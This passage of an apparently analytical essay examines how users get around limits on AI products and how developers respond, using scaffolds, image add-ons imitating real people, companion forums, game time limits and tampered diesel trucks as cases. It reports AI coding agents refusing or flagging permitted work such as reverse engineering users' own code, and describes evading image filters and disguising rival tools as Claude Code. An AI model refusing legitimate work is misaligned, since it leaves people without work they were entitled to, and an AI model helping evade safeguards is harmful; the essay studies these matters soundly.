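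Whether the assumption that people will copy whatever interests them holds depends on the price. Playing a copied song costs nothing, while a scaffold user pays for every message. The paper noted that people had to be very determined or price-sensitive to download a film when they could rent it for a few dollars. It advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and cost instead of adding more security. OpenAI's Dots and the built-in memory features probably draw people away from scaffolds in this way. But the advice is of little use to a developer that withholds a capability for safety, because it doesn't want to offer a convenient official version.

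Connection speed does not limit how these workarounds spread, because the files are small. The AI agent BabyAGI was a short script, and a file describing an AI companion's character is often shorter than a magazine article. Films, which are much larger, were slow to download in 2002, when most home users still had 56-kilobit modems.

All customers of a hosted model use the same system, so a trick that works for one will probably work for many others. But the developer can repair the flaw for everyone at once, which Rockstar couldn't do with *San Andreas*. Some workarounds, such as a scaffold that sends the model a file of notes, don't exploit a flaw, so the developer has nothing to repair.

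The darknet argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models, where users have the playing device at home.

### Image-model add-ons that imitate real people

Companies that host image generators often filter out pictures of real people, particularly sexual ones. Users of open-weight models can avoid these filters and can also download add-ons, which are small files that adjust a model to reliably produce a particular style or face.

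*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted add-ons and other model variants that imitate real people. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, the researchers found 34,439 files that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The people imitated included an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers examined about 2,000 such files more closely, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They found that 96% imitated women and saw no sign that anyone had consented. Many files had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use.

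Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the Civitai files, which averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of these accounts had uploaded a single file, and one had uploaded 975. Money can't explain much of this work, since tips to creators totaled only about $1,500, or roughly four cents per file. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since one person may collect dozens of files, or the amount of harm, since one file can produce any number of images or none.

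These add-ons spread partly because they need no repair. A model on someone's own computer doesn't change, so an add-on made for it in 2023 still works. Making a new one also takes few pictures and little time. Some creators reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised that the process took 15 minutes on a consumer machine. In August 2024, the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model. Uploads then jumped, reaching almost 2,400 in December.

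The weak point is the site that hosts the files. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, had a similar weakness because it relied on a central index that courts could order it to police. Even on Gnutella, which had no central index, a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files, and Biddle and colleagues saw those computers as the obvious targets for legal action. Hawkins and colleagues suggest something similar about Civitai's most active uploaders. By their figures, the roughly 1,400 accounts with more than one upload supplied about 96% of the files. Banning those accounts would remove nearly everything from the site, at least until the uploaders returned under new names, but it wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

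A site's rules may also matter. Hugging Face prohibits content that depicts people without their consent, and about 4% of the models the researchers sampled there imitated real people. On Civitai, whose rules were less clear, the share was 18%. The rules may explain only part of the difference, because the two samples were built slightly differently and the sites attract different users.

### Shared knowledge in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

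People who rely on a hosted model have to keep repairing what they build. Reddit's r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners, had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues studied it in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). They collected 1,506 of its top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, grouped them by subject with software, and used a language model to label them. About 37% of the posts mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI as the user's platform, while only 1.3% mentioned an open-source model or one that ran on the user's own computer. Most of these relationships therefore depended on a company that could change the model at any time.

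Experienced members wrote detailed technical tutorials for newcomers and shared instruction files meant to keep a companion's personality stable. Such guidance made up about 5% of posts. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, members recommended keeping copies of important conversations and building a custom version of ChatGPT with the companion's style written into its instructions. Memory and continuity came up in 13% of posts, and glitches in 10%.

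About 19% of posts offered help to other members, while 6% cited a need for technical support as a reason for taking part. The offers included emotional support, and the sample contained only highly ranked posts. A good tutorial is much more likely to rank highly than a beginner's question, so these figures don't show that helpers outnumber the people who need them. When the researchers repeated the labeling with a second language model, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately.

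Sticky information, meaning knowledge that is hard to pass on, limits what these users can do for each other. A tutorial can explain how to save a description of a companion's voice, but only the person who knows the companion can tell whether a reply sounds right. One member advised correcting the model whenever it drifted and praising it when it got the tone right. General tools such as memory programs can spread to thousands of people, but each user has to do much of the work of restoring a particular character themselves.

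Users of dedicated companion apps have similar trouble with repairs. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described romantic relationships with AI, mostly on Replika and Character.AI. Technical problems were the largest theme, at 31% of posts, followed by the platforms' rules, at 26%. Only 6% were mainly about the intimate relationship. People often complained that an update had taken something away, and many who objected to tighter restrictions recommended other platforms to each other. Such recommendations spread more easily than scaffolds because someone has to build and maintain a scaffold.

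### Coding agents

Until recently, someone without programming skills had to wait for a builder to package a workaround and a maintainer to repair it. Von Hippel noted that free innovations tend to exclude people who lack technical skill, as expensive products exclude people who lack money. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have weakened this barrier. The user describes a program in ordinary language, and the agent writes, runs and debugs it. Most of the companion builders whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had started with no programming experience.

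Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026) describes the change from a user's point of view. Its author had relied for years on Lex, a commercial writing assistant. He used a coding agent to build his own replacement, so that no company could alter or spoil it. A few times a week, he describes a change he wants and the agent makes it. One Saturday, while he was mostly busy building a fence, an agent produced a video-conferencing system that he has since used for staff meetings. This is one enthusiast's experience, and he didn't measure how much time he had saved overall.

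The numerical example shows why faster repairs could matter so much. Suppose a coding agent cuts each repair from 12 hours to 1.2. The maintainer whose reward is worth seven hours a month now continues in every row of the table. The developer would need about six breaking changes a month, instead of one, to make that person quit. An individual user could also keep a private copy running after the maintainer quit. With one breaking change a month, the user would spend 1.2 hours on repairs for a benefit worth two hours, and wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone.

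Building from scratch is still less attractive than copying. If the agent also cuts the build time from 100 hours to 10, the same user, with a net gain of 0.8 hours a month, needs about a year to recover those 10 hours. Installing someone else's scaffold takes an hour. Most people will probably keep starting from a shared package and using an agent to adapt and repair it.

Developers could train their coding agents to refuse to build workarounds, but a program that saves notes and calls a model on a timer is ordinary business software. Many private variations may also be harder to find and block than one popular project with a name and a public code repository.

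Private scaffolds carry security risks. Techdirt acknowledges that code from these agents can be buggy and insecure, and that people who can't read it can't check what it does. It argues that this matters less for a personal tool, where the worst outcome is a task list that fails to sync. That is reasonable for a task list, but not for an agent that reads its owner's email and can spend money. OpenClaw's users at least had outside researchers looking for flaws and a project that released fixes. Someone with a private scaffold has to find the flaws alone or trust the agent that wrote the code to find them.

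## How many people use workarounds, and who they are

Most people may never ask a coding agent to build a workaround, even if it can do so in an afternoon. A limit's effect depends heavily on uptake (the share of restricted users who adopt a workaround) and on whether those users are the ones the developer was worried about.

### The argument from friction

When a company or government restricts something, people with technical skills often say that anyone who minds can just use a workaround. They recommend a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, if a country blocks a website, or a tool that restores a feature if an app drops it.

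The argument from friction against this reply is that many people who could use a workaround never do, because some give up at each extra step, such as finding a guide, installing a program or entering a card number. When Drew Houston presented the file-storage service Dropbox in 2007, a commenter objected that Linux users could easily build the same thing from existing tools. That was technically true, but most people were never going to build it, and Dropbox became a large business. Small obstacles can matter even when they provide no real security. Until late 2024, Twitter hid a user's public posts from anyone that user had blocked. Blocked people could still read the posts by logging out, but the inconvenience probably ended many quarrels.

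Friction also affects who gets through. Suppose a scaffold takes five steps to set up, and that out of every 1,000 users, 20 badly want it and 980 are mildly curious. If a determined user has a 95% chance of completing each step and a curious one has a 50% chance, the number who finish is

$$20 \times 0.95^5 + 980 \times 0.5^5 \approx 15 + 31 = 46$$

Fewer than 5% of users have gotten around the limit, so it still restricts almost everyone. But the determined users, who were 2% of the original group, make up a third of those who have gotten around it.

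Opponents of restrictions also warn against relying on a workaround because the company may close it later, and because while it works, the people best able to object to the restriction have little reason to. Everyone else gets used to the restriction, and the company can then tighten it against a smaller group of people who look like cheats. A developer with a safety limit could find the same reasoning encouraging, because it implies that a limit can work even if some people get around it.

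Time limits on video games are a good test of the argument. Two governments imposed them on millions of children, many of whom could easily get around the limits by using a parent's account.

### South Korea's night-time ban

From November 2011, South Korean law barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The National Assembly voted in November 2021 to repeal the ban, effective January 1, 2022, according to ungovr's *South Korea*. Young people could easily bypass the ban with their parents' IDs or overseas accounts, according to *Shutdown Policy, Let There Be No Second Mistake*, an opinion column in The Asia Business Daily.

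*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey to compare about 142,000 adolescents covered by the ban, aged 15 or below, with about 102,000 older adolescents who were not. The table shows the change in the younger group's daily internet use relative to the change in the older group's.

| Year | Change in minutes a day | Could it be chance? |
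|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 | Unlikely (p = 0.001) |
| 2013 | −3.2 | Unlikely (p = 0.011) |
| 2014 | −1.1 | Yes (p = 0.384) |
| 2015 | +2.2 | Yes (p = 0.107) |

The researchers found no change in sleep or internet addiction and called the effects practically insignificant.

An average reduction of 3.6 minutes could still reflect a large effect on a few people. Most young adolescents were presumably asleep or doing something else after midnight. If 6% of them had been playing for an hour each night and all of them stopped, the average would fall by 3.6 minutes. The survey measured total internet use, so it would include time on a borrowed account if the respondent reported it honestly. But total use doesn't show whether a child borrowed an account, played earlier in the evening or watched videos instead. The fading effect is also hard to interpret. TechSpot notes that from September 2014 parents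 could ask for their children to be exempt, so some of the later night-time play may have been legal.

Records of individual play give more detail. *Protecting consumers from themselves* (2020) examined how much South Korean gamers played and spent before and after a legal restriction on playing time. The restriction reduced play on average, but it had less effect on heavy gamers, and the heaviest gamers played more. Spending hardly changed. The researchers concluded that such laws may keep light gamers from playing too much but do little to dissuade heavy ones. However, playing records can't show who is at the keyboard.

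### China's limits on minors

China's rules were much stricter. From November 2019, online game companies could let under-18s play for no more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021, minors could play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies enforce the rules by checking players' identity documents and logging minors out when their time is up.

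The best-known study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that the 2019 rule worked. It used data from Unity, whose software many developers use to make games, and covered about 7 billion hours of play in China from the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after. The researchers counted a player as heavy in a given week if they played more than four hours a day on six days. Heavy play rose from 0.77% of player profiles to 0.88%. This was far short of a doubling in the odds, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful change, and countries such as Belgium, Russia and Sweden had larger increases at the same time. During peer review, the team also checked the 2021 rule and found that heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

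The main difficulty is that Unity's data didn't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and the rule had stopped them all, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The rate sometimes moved by more than that from one week to the next, so even a perfectly effective rule could have gone unnoticed.

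The data can't support the conclusion that the policy was ineffective among minors. Zendle and colleagues still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, though they acknowledge that adults may have masked a change among minors. They also couldn't detect borrowed accounts. New installations fell slightly after the rule, which is evidence against a rush to create extra accounts, but a child who uses a parent's existing account doesn't need a new one. Unity's data also came mostly from small companies' games, which may have checked identities less carefully than Tencent, so minors could have moved to those games from stricter ones.

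Studies with data on players' ages found different results. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) tested the 2021 rule with a nationally representative survey and found that it sharply reduced minors' gaming and internet use, with "substantial but incomplete compliance". An earlier draft compares 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the rule. Among high-school students, it estimates that the rule cut daily internet use by 56 minutes, from an average of 259 minutes. The share who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points from 58%, and the share who played daily fell by 8 to 9 points from 24%.

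Daily play is the more useful measure of compliance, because the rule allowed minors to play for an hour on Saturday but not to play online games every day. A drop of 8 to 9 points from 24% means that only about a third of the daily players stopped playing daily, although some of the rest may have played offline games, which the rule didn't cover. The estimates are also imprecise, because the survey reached fewer than 1,000 people of high-school age each time. In the wider sample of 16- to 19-year-olds, which included those not in high school, the change in gaming was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison doesn't cover younger children, whose parents may supervise them more closely.

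### Borrowed accounts

Tencent's own figures looked much better than Wang's. Minors' share of playing time on its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021, the first month of the stricter rule. But such figures count a child on a parent's account as an adult, and Tencent said in December 2021 that underage players were still using adult accounts (Lv, 2021, *China's Policy to Stop Gaming Addiction in Minors Is Working*).

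The market-research firm Niko Partners surveyed 1,000 parents and 250 teenagers in 2022 to estimate how many people get around China's limits on gaming by minors. South China Morning Post's *China's young video gamers deterred by Beijing's harsh rules, but loopholes remain* reports that 82% of parents had lent their children an adult ID to play games. Yet GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds Chinese youth playing less in wake of restrictions* (2022) reports that 77% of minors were playing fewer hours per week than before, and 54% kept to the permitted hours. The Morning Post reports that 29% played more than three hours a week.

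A workaround can therefore be very common while the limit still reduces use. A parent who lends an ID gets the child past the rule once, but the child has to ask again next time. This kind of friction reduces how often people use a workaround as well as how many people use it. The 82% is also much higher than the figure in other reports cited in Wang's draft, which found that about a third of minors used parents' accounts to get around the login restrictions. Both numbers may be right if many parents lent an ID once or twice and far fewer did so regularly. Surveys of uptake need to measure regular use separately.

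Some minors replaced games with other media. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang used estimated iPhone app downloads and revenue and found that use of game apps fell after the 2021 rule, while use of social media and e-book apps rose. These estimates don't include users' ages either. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) describes a report that found minors using short-video apps and streaming services more. These substitutes can't have filled all the time high-school students saved, since their total internet use fell by almost an hour a day. But Wang found no detectable improvement in their school performance and some signs of lower mental well-being, so even a limit that changes behavior may not produce the benefit its designers wanted.

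### Tampered diesel trucks

Better sales records exist for a very different workaround, the removal of pollution controls from diesel pickup trucks. Modern diesel pickups have filters, catalysts and engine software that reduce pollution. US law forbids removing these controls, but some owners do it to avoid maintenance, save fuel or gain power. They usually need a "tune", software that reprograms the engine to run without the missing parts and show no warning light.

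The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the number of trucks from sales of tunes. Sellers generally lock each tune to one vehicle, so EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) counts each sale as one truck. Investigators gathered sales records for 45 product lines. Where they had only a distributor's records, they assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other sellers offered it, and scaled up the total. They estimated that 557,478 trucks had all their emission controls removed between 2009 and 2019. They confirmed 352,109 of these directly from the records.

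The total equals about 10% of all heavy diesel pickups registered in 2016, and about 15% of those from 2003 or later, when manufacturers had begun fitting most of these controls. EPA stresses that this is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. The count leaves out 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data, as well as trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware. But more than a third of the total is extrapolated, and some of the trucks had probably left the road by 2016.

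Even with that uncertainty, uptake was high for something that is illegal, costs money and involves dismantling part of an exhaust system. But owners don't need any skill, because companies sell the parts and shops install them. About half of the tampering happened by the time the truck was three years old. Friction seems to deter people less when they expect to benefit for years and can pay someone else to do the work.

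In tests, trucks without any controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, as they did with the controls working. EPA estimates that the tampered trucks will emit 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over the rest of their lives, along with more than 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles. The harm varies widely by truck type. The shares and the tons per truck below are calculated from EPA's totals.

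| Model years and main controls | Share of tampered trucks | Share of extra nitrogen oxides | Extra tons per truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006, exhaust recirculation and a basic catalyst | 13% | 3% | 0.2 |
| 2008–2010, the same plus a particle filter | 23% | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2007–2012, the same plus a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides | 27% | 28% | 1.1 |
| 2010 and later, a filter and a catalyst using injected fluid | 37% | 58% | 1.6 |

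Tampering did the most damage on the newest trucks because they had the best controls and would be driven for more years. A workaround for a weak safeguard matters much less, even if many people use it.

The trucks also show how a minority can cause most of a harm. Suppose a share *s* of users gets around a limit, and each of them then causes *m* times as much harm as a user who doesn't. Their share of the total harm is

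$$\frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1-s)}$$

If 15% of the trucks in an otherwise identical fleet were tampered with and emitted 30 times as much as the rest, they would produce 84% of the fleet's pollution (4.5 / 5.35). If tampering only tripled emissions, as EPA assumed for some older models, they would produce 35%. The real fleet includes both kinds of truck, so neither figure is an estimate of its actual pollution.

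If 1% of people use a workaround, each of them would have to cause 99 times as much harm as each person who doesn't for the group to account for half the total. The workaround itself might be extremely dangerous, as with workarounds for a modern truck's emissions controls, or the 1% might include most of the people who were already at risk. The second explanation is particularly relevant to chatbots, because an hour of conversation may be harmless for most people and dangerous for a few.

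### What the AI figures measure

There is apparently no good estimate of how many people use AI workarounds, or even one as good as EPA's. GitHub stars and counts of Keep4o posts measure interest rather than use. Microsoft's figure of 1% for very long Bing chats and OpenAI's 0.1% for GPT-4o give a rough idea of how many people the limits affected, but neither company reported how many of those people rebuilt what they had lost.

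Some figures do fit the argument from friction. Even in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where members had tutorials, hardly any posts mentioned open-source or local models. Censys counted roughly 21,000 OpenClaw installations, while more than 10 million people set up Meta's Muse. That ratio of almost 500 to 1 exaggerates the effect of convenience, because Censys could not count installations that their owners had secured and Meta could advertise Muse to an enormous existing audience. Still, many more people seem to want an agent than are willing to install one themselves.

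Any estimate also depends on which users it counts. Suppose an app has a million users, a new memory limit affects 20,000 of them, and 2,000 use a scaffold to rebuild the app's memory. Uptake is 0.2% of all users but 10% of those affected. The EPA's figures of 10% and 15% differ for the same reason, because the lower one includes older trucks, most of which had no controls to remove. A developer could accurately report the 0.2% and still give the impression that hardly anyone minded. The 10% is more informative for judging whether the limit works.

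OpenAI could probably measure part of this by checking how many people who regularly chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT in January 2026 were calling it through the API two months later with the same email address or payment card. This would miss anyone who had moved to another company's model, as well as customers of services such as just4o.chat, whose requests can reach OpenAI through the service's own account. A survey could find those people, especially if it compared users who faced a limit with similar users who did not, as Wang did with students on either side of their eighteenth birthday. Neither method would work well for people who hide what they are doing.

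### Heavy users

Heavy users have the most to gain from a workaround. If a scaffold takes three hours to set up and saves five minutes each time the user would have hit the limit, the user recovers the setup time after 36 uses. That takes about five weeks for someone who reaches the limit every day and three years for someone who reaches it once a month. Heavy users are also more likely to have read about scaffolds or to know somebody who has one.

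The South Korean playing records are consistent with this, since the restriction was least effective on the heaviest gamers. But *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study in rural China, suggests the opposite. It followed 459 adolescents for a year from September 2021, when the stricter Chinese rule took effect, and grouped them by their scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire. Weekly play fell 25% in the high-scoring group, from 3.5 hours to 2.6, and 13% in the other group, from 2.7 hours to 2.4.

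The Chinese result is weaker evidence because the study had no unrestricted group for comparison, and people chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower next time anyway. The two studies may also describe different people. Even the "addiction" group in the Chinese study played for only three and a half hours a week, while Zendle and colleagues' threshold for heavy play was more than 24. Many of these adolescents also had no phone of their own and had to borrow one from relatives. Heavy users are probably the most likely to get around a limit, but mainly when they control their own devices and accounts.

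### Vulnerable users

A heavy user isn't necessarily in danger. Someone may have a very long conversation because they are writing a novel, while a person in a crisis may send only a few messages. If many heavy users adopt a workaround, the developer can't conclude that its limit has failed the people it was meant to protect.

Vulnerability can make a workaround more or less likely. Choi and colleagues found that the initial drop in internet use was larger and lasted longer among girls, adolescents with poor school results, and those who exercised little. Poor results and inactivity are at most rough signs of vulnerability, but the finding doesn't support the idea that struggling children always find a way around. Children also depend on adults. A parent can make the limit much stronger by refusing to lend an ID, or remove it by lending one freely. The China Project reports that a notable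 number of parents made no effort to manage their children's playing time.

With chatbots, how long a person has to find a workaround may matter most. A person who becomes suicidal one evening is unlikely to open an API account and install a scaffold that night. Even a small obstacle could help, unless the person opens a different chatbot, which takes a minute. Someone who has depended on an AI companion for months has plenty of time and a strong motive to learn, like the builders Feng and colleagues interviewed. Vulnerable people who are attached to a companion would have the same motive, though the builders' attachment doesn't show that they were vulnerable themselves.

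Uptake could be low overall but high among vulnerable users. If they make up 2% of users and half of them adopt a workaround, that adds only one percentage point to the total. A developer that saw total uptake of just over 1% might conclude that friction was working, even though half of the people it wanted to protect were using the workaround. The groups of most concern can be even smaller. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and their behavior would hardly show up in a general survey.

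### Deliberate misusers

People who want to harm others, for instance through fraud, have a reason to look for a workaround from the start. Friction can deter the impulsive ones, but it does less against those who expect to profit, because they can set up a workaround once and use it on many victims, just as a truck owner pays for a tune once and benefits from it for years. A product-level limit may not affect them at all. For example, a cap on ChatGPT's conversation length is irrelevant to a fraudster who already uses the API or an open-weight model.

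Not all misusers need skill. Most people who used the Civitai add-ons that imitate real people only had to download them. Similarly, a small number of companies wrote the tunes for the trucks, and hundreds of thousands of owners installed them. Once such suppliers exist, the price and the trouble of finding the product are the main obstacles for casual misusers, so the difficulty of the original technical work is a poor guide to how many people will use it.

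It also matters more when a few misusers get around a limit than when a few heavy users do. A break reminder that reaches 95% of people who would otherwise talk to a chatbot all night has probably done most of the good it can, because each person's use mainly affects that person. If a safeguard stops 95% of would-be cyberattackers, the remaining 5% may still attack thousands of victims, and they are likely to include the most capable attackers.

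## How developers respond, and how long limits last

A developer whose users get around a limit can block the technical workaround, suspend accounts, change prices, enforce contracts or the law, or offer the capability officially. All five have drawbacks for the developer, and the first four also harm people who did nothing wrong. In 2026, Anthropic used all five in a single dispute over software that let subscribers run Claude outside Anthropic's own apps.

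### Anthropic and outside software

Anthropic sells Claude by the token through its API and at a flat monthly price through subscriptions, which include its coding agent, Claude Code. Rival tools such as OpenCode let people log in with a Claude subscription and made the requests look like Claude Code's. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the reason was that outside tools caused bugs Anthropic couldn't diagnose, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Many users suspected the real reason was cost. One wrote that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices, while the Max plan cost $200.

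Anthropic's automatic filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to restore them. Later detection methods made similar mistakes. A user on Hacker News showed that Claude Code cut him off and used up his session's allowance because a note in his project's history contained an identifier from OpenClaw, the always-on agent. He wasn't running OpenClaw. A filter that looks for such traces can flag anyone who writes about the tool or downloads a project that mentions it.

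Anthropic also turned to lawyers. Devereaux reports in *OpenCode, Anthropic and the platform control question* that OpenCode stopped automatically loading its Claude subscription plug-in after the lawyers contacted it, and that its users published a replacement the same day. Legal pressure works on a company with an address and investors, but much less well on volunteers who can each post a few files.

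Contracts are more effective against large customers. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic cut off Claude access for OpenAI in August 2025 and for staff at xAI in January 2026, under terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Cutting off a company can also hurt its customers. In June 2025, the coding service Windsurf lost nearly all of its direct Claude capacity with less than a week's notice and had to stop offering the models to free users.

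*Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients*, from the newsletter 12 Grams of Carbon, defends the January block. It argues that most outside tools belong to well-funded companies and that OpenCode had announced its own $200 plan a few days before the block. VentureBeat reports that OpenCode launched the plan after the block, as a way around it. The order matters because it determines whether Anthropic was responding to a competing plan or prompted OpenCode to launch one.

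On April 4, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, although OpenClaw users could still reach Claude by paying for each token. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions weren't designed for such heavy use and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source.

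A developer can raise prices without identifying wrongdoers, but the increase hits hobbyists harder than companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before. It also puts a full day of autonomous running at $1,000 to $5,000 in API costs. That estimate seems far too high for a typical owner, since $1,000 would buy 333 million input tokens at Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million. Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance.

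### The June reversal

In May, Anthropic announced that from June 15 subscribers could again use outside agents, but that this use would draw on a separate monthly credit. Zed, a code editor whose users the change affected, listed the credits as $20, $100 or $200, depending on the subscription, with further use billed at API prices. Someone who had been getting $1,000 worth of outside use a month from a $200 subscription would have paid another $800 for use beyond the credit. The new terms also covered Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and a command for running Claude Code from other programs.

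Customers reacted angrily, and some said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI encouraged them by offering new business customers two free months, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports. Anthropic paused the change on June 15, the day it was due. DevOps.com's *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* suggests likely reasons besides the complaints: OpenAI was reportedly considering price cuts, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public, and a proposed class action accused the company of overstating what its top plans provided.

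Anthropic had paused a price increase, which some users mistook for the end of a ban. Its help page, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, stated that the Agent SDK and third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits. Yet in July the programmer Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, found that he was still being billed by the token when he logged in to Pi, an outside coding agent, with his subscription. The pause probably covered apps built on the Agent SDK and left the April rule in place for tools such as Pi.

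Anthropic has since added official routes. From October 7, it gave Max subscribers $100 or $200 a month in API credits, which they can spend on their own agents. The cheaper Pro plan is excluded, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. In November, the company began testing a way for people to pay for an outside app's use of Claude from their own account, with a monthly cap of at most $50 for apps still in testing, according to TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算”*. Outside developers still may not offer a Claude subscription login in their apps, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this ban without warning, according to its *Legal and compliance*.

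In this dispute, Anthropic cited bugs and capacity, not safety, and it sold the same models through the API throughout. Some users have also kept Claude Code as the scaffold but connected it to cheaper models, including OpenAI's, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*.

### Game cloning

In late October 2026, Claude Code began refusing to recreate existing video games. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, found no announcement or changelog entry for the change. On October 30, Addy Osmani of Anthropic explained that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for the model Opus 5.5, because using Claude to infringe intellectual property violated its usage policy. In his statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong,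 2026), he promised that Claude Code would still help build original games and games in an established genre. He invited people to send him refusals that affected their own work.

One such complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Anthropic's support bot told the owner that the policy had no exceptions, though staff later took over the case. The owner asked for a way to verify professional work. Another user objected that such a project is an unlicensed copy unless the clients hold the rights. The model cannot tell from the code whether a project is licensed, because licensed and pirated projects can look identical.

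The rule also worked unevenly. By the owner's account, Claude kept doing the work after the instruction was added, and refused only once the owner asked it to check whether the rule applied. It then refused in new sessions too, which another user suggested was because the project's saved notes or history now contained the refusal. Prompt instructions are easy to add, but their effect depends on how the model interprets them, as with the agents that Feng and colleagues examined.

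### Reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished program or device works without its source code. Reverse Engineer Anything, an open-source project, connects coding agents to professional tools for this work. It had more than 200,000 GitHub stars by October 2026, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026). People used it to revive devices that manufacturers had abandoned, remove advertising from smart TVs and install new software on old hardware.

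Within weeks, some users ran into safeguards. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of banned Codex users to October 12. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes a user who had worked on Samsung TVs and lost his OpenAI account for "cyber abuse". Others received warnings after asking Codex to examine their own code. Claude users reported refusals, though apparently no bans.

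*Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially banned reverse engineering. Both had safeguards against cyberattacks, which can begin with the same analysis. In Claude Code, a flagged request moves the whole session to the older Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. On October 26, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that his company's blocks were "mostly accidental", that Codex users were allowed to reverse engineer, and that a fix was coming. People were still complaining two weeks later.

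An overly broad cybersecurity filter is a more likely explanation than Koebler's view that big AI companies are protecting other big companies from customers who want control of the devices they bought. The filter would also explain why people were flagged while working on their own code. Constantin reports, for example, that Claude's cybersecurity safeguards flagged a developer's security review of their own game. The copyright rule on games was a separate measure introduced at about the same time.

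Such mistakes are hard to avoid when most people doing an activity are harmless. Suppose 10,000 people use coding agents for reverse engineering and 50 of them plan attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 45 attackers and 199 innocent people, so about 82% of the flags would be wrong. Those 199 people get somewhat worse answers if the penalty is a response from an older model, but if their accounts are suspended, they may lose their work and saved conversations, and the company has to pay staff to hear their appeals.

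Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, argue that the law has relied on the difficulty of reverse engineering to separate permissible study from impermissible copying. AI agents have made reverse engineering too easy for that to work. AI companies now have to judge a user's purpose directly, with classifiers that receive only a request and some code.

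### Linux on the PlayStation 3

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 with a feature, OtherOS, that let owners install the Linux operating system. Hobbyists wrote software for it, and the US Air Force connected about 1,700 of the consoles to make a cheap supercomputer. In January 2010, the hacker George Hotz published an attack that used OtherOS to get past part of the console's security. On April 1, Sony cited security concerns and released an update that removed the feature.

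Sony couldn't force owners to install the update. Those who refused kept Linux but lost access to Sony's online service and, eventually, new games. Removing Linux therefore harmed people who had bought the console partly for that advertised feature and had never copied a game. The Air Force kept its existing machines but could no longer easily replace broken ones. Sony settled a class action over the removal for $3.75 million.

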